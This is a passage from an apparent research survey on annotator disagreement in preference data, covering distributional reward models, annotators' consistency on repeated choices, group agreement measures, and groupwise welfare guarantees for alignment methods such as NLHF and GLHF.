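When both responses have the same mean reward and the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 20% ties, with 23% of annotators significantly preferring each response. An ordinary reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases. Training compares the predicted shares with the annotators' actual answers. It also allows for correlation between the two rewards, because people tend to judge similar responses alike.

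The test measured how well the models identified pairs with significantly diverging preferences. Its metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher divergence score than a randomly chosen non-diverging one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
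| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The reported gain of 0.16 is the difference between the best distributional model and a Bradley–Terry model on each dataset. On MultiPref, a larger public reward model, Skywork, scored 0.494, which reduces the gain to 0.12. The distributional models predict choices about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models. But an AUROC of 0.615 is modest, and AUROC measures only how well a model ranks pairs by disagreement. A model could rank them perfectly and still predict the wrong amount of disagreement, so its variances are not yet an estimate of the loss floor.

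Language models used as judges have a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, 73.1% of agreed pairs and 42.6% of ties. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who used this judge to check how well a model serves a group would partly be measuring how the judge treats refusals.

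### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, let the annotators themselves decide which labels were mistakes. The task was natural language inference, where people judge whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false, or does neither. The researchers chose 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and the study had two rounds:

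1. Four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgements.

A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accept their own explanation. Any variation that remains after errors are removed counts as valid. In one example of an error, an annotator had marked "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5" as true, given a text that mentioned prices of 5 or 6 cents. In the second round, that person rejected the explanation, and so did everyone else.

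Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. On 188 of the 500 items, at least one person rejected an explanation of their own, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing the rejected explanations raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but this is less informative because discarding unpopular answers is bound to increase agreement. After annotators withdrew their own mistakes, items still had 1.5 labels on average, down from 1.76. Error and valid variation were both common, often on the same item.

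These results are also relevant to methods that treat dissent as a sign of error, such as Cao and colleagues' RE-PO. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 rarest, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Rare labels were more likely to be wrong, but the annotators who chose them still defended more than half of these 100. GPT-4, which was also given the explanations, did slightly better, since 46 of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect were errors.

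The second round also has weaknesses. Annotators saw other people's arguments before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds instead of discovering a mistake. Others may have defended an explanation because they remembered writing it. And because the researchers chose items with a history of disagreement, the error rate does not apply to ordinary data.

Preference pairs would need a different test of validity. An explanation in the original task can be wrong about what a sentence means, but "I prefer the shorter answer" cannot be wrong in that way. A version for preferences could work as follows:

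1. Each annotator chooses a response and immediately writes down the reason.
2. A month or more later, the annotator sees the same pair without any explanations and chooses again.
3. The annotator then reads all the explanations and marks those that misdescribe a response, for instance by overlooking a factual error.
4. A choice counts as a mistake only if its author withdraws it because of a misreading.

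The second step would keep other people's arguments from influencing the repeated choice, so it would also provide the data needed to measure persistent disagreement. The procedure would take considerable time. In the original study, each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for a total of 164 hours across all annotators for 500 items. Those items were only a sentence or two long, whereas chatbot responses are often hundreds of words long.

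### When to keep disagreement

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that how developers should treat disagreement depends on the task. They define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and signal as disagreement that arises because people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Developers should remove disagreement as noise when the task is to count the words in a document, but keep the distribution of answers when it is to recognise sexist or political language, where there may be no single correct label. Tasks such as image classification fall in between, because clear guidelines still leave some ambiguous cases.

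They also warn that annotators make ordinary mistakes even on subjective tasks, so developers should train them, keep sessions short and run pilot studies before treating disagreement as meaningful. But definitions can be too strict. They describe a study of television violence in which coders agreed closely, yet *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series. Such agreement would lower a group's loss floor without making the labels a better record of what its members think.

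Their case study shows how hard it is to act on this advice. They had two filters for blocking controversial questions, and asked 80 people whether 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21. The researchers averaged the answers, found that most leaned towards "yes", and chose the stricter filter. Averaging is reasonable because a product with one filter needs one policy, but it discards the disagreement they had argued for keeping.

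Preference pairs are also hard to place on their scale, because a single pair can involve more than one type of disagreement. For example, one response may have a warmer tone but contain a wrong date. Disagreement about the date is noise, while disagreement about the tone may be signal, and the recorded choice combines the two.

Several researchers go further in treating disagreement as signal. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) holds that some disagreement in human feedback is valid pluralism, and that combining the labels determines which interpretations the model can still learn. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health chatbots, attributes its experts' disagreement to different frameworks and norms, not to demographics. If so, giving a model an expert's age or country would do little to lower its loss, but giving it the expert's framework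 might lower it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a recorded choice does not always reflect a genuine preference. It may instead reflect a preference that the person made up on the spot, a fault in the questionnaire, or no preference at all. One annotator in their data scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An auditor who saw only one of those scores next to another person's could easily have found a sensible reason for the difference.

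Ghafouri and colleagues also describe annotators who interpret the same criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each may answer consistently, so asking again would not reveal that they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend clearer questions in such cases and personalisation only where people's values differ. Interviews about how annotators understand the criteria could help tell the two cases apart. The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, though, because someone who reads "helpful" as "supportive" may also want supportive answers.

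### Reward models and judges on contested answers

With only a few labels per pair, it is hard to tell a contested pair from an unlucky sample. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared the average human preference with scores from reward models, from language models acting as judges, and from ordinary language models, whose scores were based on the response's perplexity.

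The table gives rank correlations for all pairs, for the 65% that most annotators considered similar in quality, and for the 65% with the most disagreement about the winner.

| Source of the score | All pairs | Similar quality | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.169 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.246 | 0.157 | 0.108 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.164 | 0.115 | 0.035 |
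| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.239 | 0.204 | 0.032 |
| Tülu 3 70B, perplexity | 0.463 | 0.360 | 0.319 |

Jiang and colleagues interpret the decline as poor calibration to people's individual preferences. However, some of the decline would occur even if a model predicted each pair's soft label perfectly, because selecting disputed pairs removes those with a clear winner. The remaining averages lie close together, so chance has more influence on their order, which lowers the correlation. Comparing the average of half the annotators with that of the other half would show how high the correlation could go.

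The last row suggests that the limit is not close to zero. Perplexity scores from an ordinary language model had a correlation of 0.319 on the disputed pairs, while GPT-4o's judgements had almost none. With 325 pairs, the standard error is about 0.06, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The preferences were therefore partly predictable in a way that GPT-4o's judgements didn't capture. This is evidence of neglect on disputed pairs, but it doesn't show how much, because a correlation cannot be converted into an excess loss. The comparison also didn't test whether any model could predict how people would split, since it used only their average preference.

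### What an audit says about one group's loss

An audit's list of causes is not enough to determine the loss floor. Suppose four annotators split on 39% of a group's pairs, ignoring ties and preference strength. The Bayes error could be from about 12%, if every pair has the same minority share, to 22%, if each pair is either unanimous or evenly split. Knowing that length was a factor in 38% of those splits does not narrow the range. The individual labels are more useful than the list, provided developers know which annotators belong to the group.

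Identifying the cause of a disagreement also doesn't distinguish neglect from the other explanations. Suppose an audit finds that answer length accounts for many of the choices a model predicts badly for one country. The country's annotators may all prefer short answers while the model predicts that they prefer long ones, which is neglect. They may instead have lasting differences with each other over length, or each of them may choose inconsistently. Saravanan and colleagues make the related point that taxonomies like Zhang and colleagues' identify causes in real data but don't show what one can prove about those causes from the data.

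An audit can still help developers decide what to measure next. If length is the main source of disagreement, they can check whether the model's error on the group's choices varies with the difference in length between responses, and whether an annotator's earlier choices between long and short responses help predict later ones. If unclear prompts are the main source, they can rewrite a sample of them to specify what the user wants and see whether the group's disagreement rate falls.

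## How stable annotators' choices are, and whether groups agree internally

Few researchers have asked people to choose between the same chatbot responses more than once. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for judging generated text contain no data on how consistently each human annotator answers.

### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tested whether people like answers that draw on personal information, includes a small repeat study. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one that used stored memories about them and one that did not. They could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or much better. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons in total, without seeing their earlier choices.

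| First answer | Same side on repeat | Rate | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the repeat rate. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability $a$, two independent answers match with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. A repeat rate of 68% gives $a = 0.8$. If every choice were equally reliable, even a model that always predicted each person's usual favourite would be correct only 80% of the time.

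That limit would be lower if some choices were more reliable than others, falling to 68% in the extreme case where 36% of the choices are completely fixed and the rest are coin tosses. Within-person noise alone would add between 0.44 and 0.50 nats to the lowest achievable log loss.

These limits affect how to interpret a model's accuracy. The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of the clear ("much better") preferences of participants it had not seen. The limit for those preferences is somewhere between 74% and 85%, so the model may be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the best possible accuracy.

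The sample is too small to say much more. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the repeat rate would be 57% to 79%, and the limit for equally reliable choices would be between 69% and 88%. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between slight and strong preferences is 15 percentage points, or about 1.4 standard errors, yet the researchers relied on it when they left slight preferences out of their model tests.

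The 68% repeat rate also depends on how ties were counted. All 75 first answers favoured one response, but participants could call a tie on the repeat, and this counted as a change. Ties made up 18% of the study's main judgements. If 18% of repeats were also ties, and half of those participants would have kept their original choice if forced to choose, the repeat rate would be 77% and the limit 87%.

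The study also cannot measure persistent disagreement, which requires comparing the repeat rate with how often different people disagree. Participants judged answers to their own queries, so no two people saw the same pair.

### Larger repeat studies of other judgements

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured both rates on four language tasks. Sixteen people labelled 50 items per task and labelled them again two weeks later. The last column below divides the second rate by the first. This ratio gives the share of disagreement due to within-person noise, by the same reasoning as for two-way choices.

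| Task | Two people disagree | One person's answers differ | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

On these items, people disagreed with their own earlier answers nearly as often as with other people. Individual annotators repeated their earlier answers between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, a range too narrow for a few careless annotators to explain the result. An earlier study of hate speech, cited by Abercrombie and colleagues, found almost the same average, 74.5%. But Abercrombie and colleagues had picked items on which previous annotators disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary items.

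Abercrombie and colleagues also searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported repeat agreement. Over a quarter of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out the time between an annotator's two answers. That interval matters because consistency fell as it grew in two of the papers, which compared different intervals.

They had hoped to use the two rates to sort individual items. When annotators disagreed with each other, stable choices would suggest that the item was subjective, and unstable choices that it was ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers read the items and labelled them subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These labels had no significant relationship with the measured rates. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other (Cohen's kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), so the test could not have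 confirmed the scheme even if it were right.

Moral choices gave a different result. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed the answers of 52 people who responded to the same six questions up to 20 times over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice. Over 99% of choices favoured the same patient on the three uncontroversial questions, but the group was divided on the other three.

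| Controversial question | Split between patients | Average share of a person's answers that match their usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Second | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| Third | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

The second question divides the group about as evenly as the running example's group B, where 55% prefer the first response, yet most people kept to their usual answer. The averages and their spread imply that one person's two answers would differ about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for answers from two different people. More than half of the disagreement on each of the three questions was therefore persistent, compared with less than a quarter in Abercrombie and colleagues' tasks.

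The remaining inconsistency fits a real but weak preference better than random clicking. People took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the second question. They were also less consistent when a model of their own priorities rated the two patients about equally. The sample may overstate consistency, though, because Boerstler and colleagues dropped the 30 of 82 recruits who answered fewer than half of the questions.

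The share of noise varies too much between tasks for developers to use an estimate from another dataset. How researchers report consistency also matters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. But on a preference scale, a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

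A group's average preference can be stable even when its members' choices are not, because a large group of people who each choose almost at random can still produce the same average twice. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies adverts placed in chatbot responses, split its human data randomly in half and compared the overall preferences in each half. The reliability was about 0.97, which the paper warns is not a ceiling on human performance.

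Language models used as annotators also give unstable verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each on comparisons of chatbot conversations, with identical prompts and settings. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons, so two of its runs agreed, on average, between 61% and 74% of the time.

### Agreement within and between groups

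Stable differences between people may or may not follow the group lines that developers use. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose three measures to find out:

- **In-group agreement** is how much members of a group agree with each other, after allowing for chance. It is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
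- **Cross-group agreement** is the same quantity for pairs made up of one member and one outsider.
- **The Group Association Index** is in-group agreement divided by cross-group agreement.

An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders, so knowing the group should help to predict their answers. An index near 1 means that knowing the group helps little. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, which suggests that the group is divided by some other factor.

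Prabhakaran and colleagues check whether an index could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the demographic profiles among the annotators and recalculating the index. Each person's answers stay together, so the test accounts for the similarity among one person's labels.

They applied the measures to DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. All 104 annotators in the analysis judged every conversation. Neither age nor gender alone showed a significant association, but several combinations of ethnicity and gender did.

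| Group | People | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only the index for white men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The group had nine people, so its 350 conversations describe those nine precisely but not white men in general.

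A group can have a high index without having a low loss floor. In a second dataset, on offensive social-media posts, annotators over 50 from China and culturally related countries had an index of 2.2, one of the two highest. Their in-group agreement was only 0.137, but the index was high because their agreement with outsiders was even lower, at 0.061.

In-group agreement doesn't directly measure the floor either, because it corrects for chance. White men in DICES called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. If "unsure" answers are ignored, two of them would disagree about 37.5% of the time by chance, so their agreement score of 0.218 implies actual disagreement of about 29%. For a group that used both labels equally, the same score would imply 39%. Developers should estimate the floor from the actual disagreement rate.

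### Safety ratings of images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset with similar numbers of people in each group. The researchers recruited for 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and 637 people remained after quality checks. Together, these people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, with 20 to 30 or more ratings per image. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports the agreement measures for the main groups.

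| Group | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 |
| White | 0.268 | 0.252 | 1.06 |
| South Asian | 0.258 | 0.248 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.99 |
| East Asian | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.98 |
| Women | 0.253 | 0.243 | 1.04 |
| Men | 0.238 | 0.243 | 0.98 |
| Gen Z | 0.251 | 0.242 | 1.04 |
| Millennials | 0.259 | 0.247 | 1.05 |
| Gen X | 0.233 | 0.242 | 0.97 |

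Only the index for Black raters stayed significant after correction. These raters agreed with each other about as much as members of other groups did, but agreed less with raters outside their group. Narrower groups sometimes had higher indices. Rastogi and colleagues report 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters and 1.30 for Black millennials, but only 1.06 for Black members of Gen X. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters were split.

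Mishra and colleagues also tested whether each group gave higher harm scores to the images that reference raters judged harmful. When the reference raters were all the other raters, groups of Black raters matched them least. When they were raters trained on written safety guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups had the weakest match on one of the two main measures. A model trained on pooled ratings could therefore neglect different people than a model trained on the guidelines would.

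The differences in average ratings were small. A randomly chosen Black rater gives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen white rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure is 0.55 for women over men and 0.503 for Gen Z over Gen X. With about 32,000 ratings, all three differences are statistically significant, but none would help much to predict an individual's rating.

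### How much demographics explain

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this directly on five datasets (including DICES-350) with 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels in total. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label a particular person gave a text. They gave some versions only the text, and others also the person's age, gender, race and education, an identification number for that person, or both.

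For annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions on new texts a little, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The small gain from demographics had come mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which suggests that the model used the combination to identify individuals.

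The result is also evidence that not all disagreement is noise. The model can use an identification number only through what it has learned from that person's other answers. If people chose at random around a shared view, the number would not help the model predict their answers on new texts.

Some of that benefit may not carry over to preferences between responses. A person who rates everything as highly offensive gives predictable ratings, but this habit cancels out when they compare two responses. Kirk and colleagues' PRISM project, which Orlikowski and colleagues cite for its work on preferences, collected individual feedback on language models and would be well suited to repeating the test.

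Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, are more optimistic about demographics. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts that specialise. It works in three steps:

1. Combine a numerical representation of the text with learned representations of the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups.
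2. Use a small network to score the experts, and select the best two or three.
3. Average the selected experts' outputs according to their scores, and predict the annotator's rating from the result.

Across five datasets, DEM-MoE did best where annotators disagreed a lot and demographics predicted their ratings. On a large collection of toxic comments, it had the lowest average error in every demographic group. On DICES, where demographics predicted little, the fine-tuned Llama model did better.

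These results don't contradict those of Orlikowski and colleagues. DEM-MoE also takes the annotator's identity as input, and between 40% and 92% of annotators appeared in both training and test data, so its advantage could come from learning individual habits more efficiently. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be noise and suggest checking whether annotators agree with themselves.

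Naming a group in the prompt can make predictions worse. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared the predictions of 23 language models with each group's full distribution of ratings for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without demographic information, the models matched white, college-educated annotators best. Prompting instruction-tuned models to take a group's view moved their predictions towards the actual ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. A group-conditioned model that wasn't trained on the group's own data can therefore have a higher excess loss than a model given no information about the user.

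### Reading agreement and loss together

In-group agreement roughly indicates the loss floor, so it can be compared with the model's loss. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations. High agreement here means that two members seldom choose different responses to the same pair, regardless of the chance-corrected score.

| | Low model loss | High model loss |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | The model predicts the group well | The clearest sign of neglect |
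| **Low agreement** | The model knows about individuals, or the measurement is wrong | Unsettled until developers subtract the floor |

**High agreement and high loss.** If two members disagree on 18% of pairs, as in group A of the running example, the floor is at most 0.325 nats. If the model's loss is 0.60 nats, at least 0.275 is excess, so developers can see the problem without a precise floor. Cross-group agreement helps explain the excess. If members also agree with outsiders, the model may be predicting everyone's preferences poorly. If they don't, a shared model may be following the outsiders' preferences, and giving the group more weight or adding a group label could help.

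When a group's members agree with each other and the group's loss is low, the model predicts what they choose, and giving the group extra weight would help little. This holds only if developers measured the loss on new records.

When agreement within a group is low, a high loss doesn't by itself show neglect. If two members disagree on 49.5% of pairs, as in group B, the floor is between 0.686 and 0.688 nats. A loss of 0.69 would mean that the model is doing almost as well as it can. A loss of 0.80 would be at least 0.11 above the floor, about the same excess as A's in the running example, and would mean that the group is neglected.

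**Low agreement and low loss.** A loss of 0.50 on a group like B would be well below the floor. The model may have information about individual members, its training data may have included the test labels, or developers may have scored it on majority answers.

The image-safety study suggests how much the floors might differ. Suppose pairwise preferences showed the same in-group agreement as the study's ratings, and developers randomised response order so that chance disagreement is 50%. White raters, who had the highest agreement of the five ethnic groups, would then have a floor between 0.507 and 0.552 nats, while East Asian raters, who had the lowest, would have a floor of at most 0.572 nats.

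The two floors could then differ by at most 0.065 nats. If the model's loss on East Asian raters exceeded its loss on white raters by more than that, disagreement could not explain the whole gap, so at least part of it would be neglect.

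## When a high loss floor is itself a sign of poor service

A model that correctly predicts group B's 55/45 split has no excess loss. But whichever response the model writes, close to half the group would have chosen the other. Słowik and Bottou advise developers to ask whether a group's baseline is acceptable, which excess loss does not measure.

A group may be poorly served even when its excess loss is low. People's choices may not show how much the responses are worth to them, the group's average may hide a poorly served subgroup, or the labels may be noisy because someone collected them carelessly.

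### What a correct prediction leaves out

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure a response's value to a user as a utility from 0 to 1. A group's welfare is the average utility its members get from the responses they receive. Their first example has two responses and two equally common types of user. One type values the responses at 1 and 0, the other at 0 and 1. If everyone gets the same response, or the same random mix of the two, welfare is 1/2. A policy that knows each user's type can give everyone their favourite, which raises welfare to 1.

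A high loss floor is a warning of poor service, but it doesn't prove it. A model that doesn't know the types does best by predicting a 50/50 split, which gives a loss of 0.693. Its excess loss is then zero, yet welfare cannot exceed 1/2. The loss would also be 0.693 if everyone valued both responses at 0.8, but then either response would give a welfare of 0.8 and nobody could gain from getting the other.

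Choices may also fail to show which response is best on average, as Shirali and colleagues found. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much welfare this can cost. They assume that a user prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $u$ is the user's utility and a larger $\beta$ makes choices follow utility more reliably. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in DPO.)

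The proof uses populations like the following, with $\beta = 4$. About 28% of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 72% value that response at 0 and the others at 0.2. Every comparison then splits evenly, so a model that always predicts 50% has no excess loss. But the first response gives a welfare of 0.28 and each of the others only 0.14, and no one can tell from the choices which response is more valuable.

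Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the welfare of the best possible policy divided by the welfare of the learned one. With a single comparison from each user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

which is about 2.07 when $\beta$ is 4. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches this limit as data accumulate. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat, on average, in a head-to-head comparison. Standard RLHF and DPO can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in $\beta$ when the policy must stay close to a reference model. According to Brodkey and colleagues, a 2026 analysis by Oko and colleagues found that limiting the size of the learned rewards avoids this exponential growth under some conditions.

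### Each group's own best mix

NLHF's guarantee covers the population as a whole. Brodkey and colleagues extend it to every group on a list fixed in advance, and the groups may overlap. Their benchmark for group $k$ is $W_k^*$, the highest welfare that any fixed mix of responses could give the group. A fixed mix offers every member the same probabilities, and it must stay within a set distance of the reference model. A policy $\pi$ that gives the group welfare $W_k(\pi)$ has a distortion of

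$$\text{Dist}_k(\pi) = \frac{W_k^*}{W_k(\pi)}.$$

A distortion of 1 means that the policy matches the benchmark, just as an excess loss of zero means that a model matches the floor. It leaves the same question open, because in the two-type example a distortion of 1 for the whole population means a welfare of only 1/2. Brodkey and colleagues therefore also consider how far the benchmark falls short of giving each member their favourite response:

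$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\max_a U(a)\big] - W_k^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_k\big[\max_a U(a)\big] - \max_{q} W_k(q)}_{\text{disagreement within the group}} + \underbrace{\max_{q} W_k(q) - W_k^*}_{\text{cost of staying near the reference}}.$$

Here $U(a)$ is a member's utility for response $a$, and $q$ ranges over all mixes, however far from the reference. In the two-type example without a distance limit, the shortfall is 1/2 and comes entirely from disagreement. Now suppose every member values the first response at 1 and the second at 0, the reference model gives each response half the time, and the distance limit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 nats. The best permitted mix gives the first response only about 72% of the time, so the shortfall is about 0.28 and comes entirely from the limit. This group would benefit from a looser limit but not from personalisation.

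Their algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps a mix of responses and a weight for each group. It takes one comparison from each user:

1. Average the mixes of all the groups the user belongs to, according to the groups' weights. This is the current policy for that user.
2. Ask the user to compare two responses. In the "active" version, the first comes from the current policy and the second is a random alternative. In the "passive" version, both are random.
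3. Use the result to estimate how well each response would do against the current policy, correcting for how likely the algorithm was to ask about that pair.
4. Update every group the user belongs to. Raise the group's weight if its own mix would have beaten the current policy, and shift the mix towards the winner. If the mix is now too far from the reference model, bring it back to the limit.
5. After the last user, average the policies from all the rounds.

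The result is one policy that depends on a user's group memberships. For each group, the guarantee limits the average margin by which members could prefer some fixed mix to this policy. Apart from a very slowly growing term, the limit shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{R\,(\tau + \log (K/\delta))}{T\,p_k}},$$

where $T$ is the number of users, $p_k$ the group's share of them, $K$ the number of groups, $\tau$ the distance limit and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. With $m$ possible responses, $R$ is $m-1$ in the active version and $m(m-1)/2$ in the passive one. The welfare guarantee follows from this limit and has the same worst-case factor as before. It becomes much stronger if a group's members nearly agree on a favourite that the policy is free to give, and its distortion then approaches 1. The gap between predicting choices and serving people is therefore most serious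 for divided groups.

### Coffee drinkers and simulated readers

The main test used ratings from 3,369 people, who each scored four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who gave their own coffee expertise a rating of 1 to 4, people with children, and people who worked from home.

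In a second study, researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. They assembled 1,664 artificial respondents from those ratings, using 167 to choose the groups and the other 1,497 for the analysis. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-off group.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
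| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-off group got roughly 93% of its benchmark welfare with GLHF and 78% with NLHF. Serving the coffees at random was better for that group than either method that learned one mix for everyone. Those methods raised the population's welfare but lowered that of several subgroups. Random selection did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were false.

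Both studies favour GLHF in some ways. The researchers chose groups partly because their preferences differed from the population's, and had explored the coffee data beforehand. They compared GLHF only with methods that ignore group membership, so the results don't show that it beats other group-aware methods. The welfare figures also assume that a step on the rating scale is worth the same to everyone. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing responses to many prompts, and the second study contains no human preferences. In the main tests, the higher-rated option always won, a setting where the theory gives no finite guarantee. But GLHF kept its advantage with noisier choices. At $\beta = 4$, its figures were 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the synthetic ratings, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for NLHF.

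Developers can reply to the first objection by measuring satisfaction as well as choices. They could ask members to rate both the responses they receive and their favourite responses, then compare the ratings. The reliability of this comparison depends on how similarly members use the rating scale.

### Subgroups behind a good average

In the coffee study, NLHF's distortion for the whole population was 1.005, so service was almost perfect by the population's own benchmark. The worst-off group's distortion still averaged 1.28.

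Preference loss can hide a subgroup in the same way. In the version of group B where half the members pick the first response 90% of the time and half 20%, a prediction of 55% has no excess loss for the group as a whole. Compared with a model that predicts the correct rate for each half, its excess loss is 0.293 nats for the first half and 0.258 for the second. The average, 0.275, equals B's persistent disagreement. Part of the group's apparently unavoidable loss floor is therefore excess loss for its members.

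A group with a low loss floor can also include people who are poorly served. If the 10% of group A who reject the first response always do so, the correct group prediction of 90% gives them a loss of 2.30 nats, about seven times the group's average. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case among eight simulated users. One user agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices failed to capture that user's preferences. A separate model for each user did capture them, but a model that combined shared and personal preferences did so only partly.

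Checking more groups helps, but the results can still be misleading when groups overlap. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user who all value response A at 1 and response B at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. If only the second kind receives A, each group has a welfare of 1/2, but the population's welfare is 1/3, because the well-served users count towards both groups' averages. Measuring each member's shortfall from their own favourite avoids the problem, because a shortfall cannot be negative, so one member's good service cannot cancel another's bad service.

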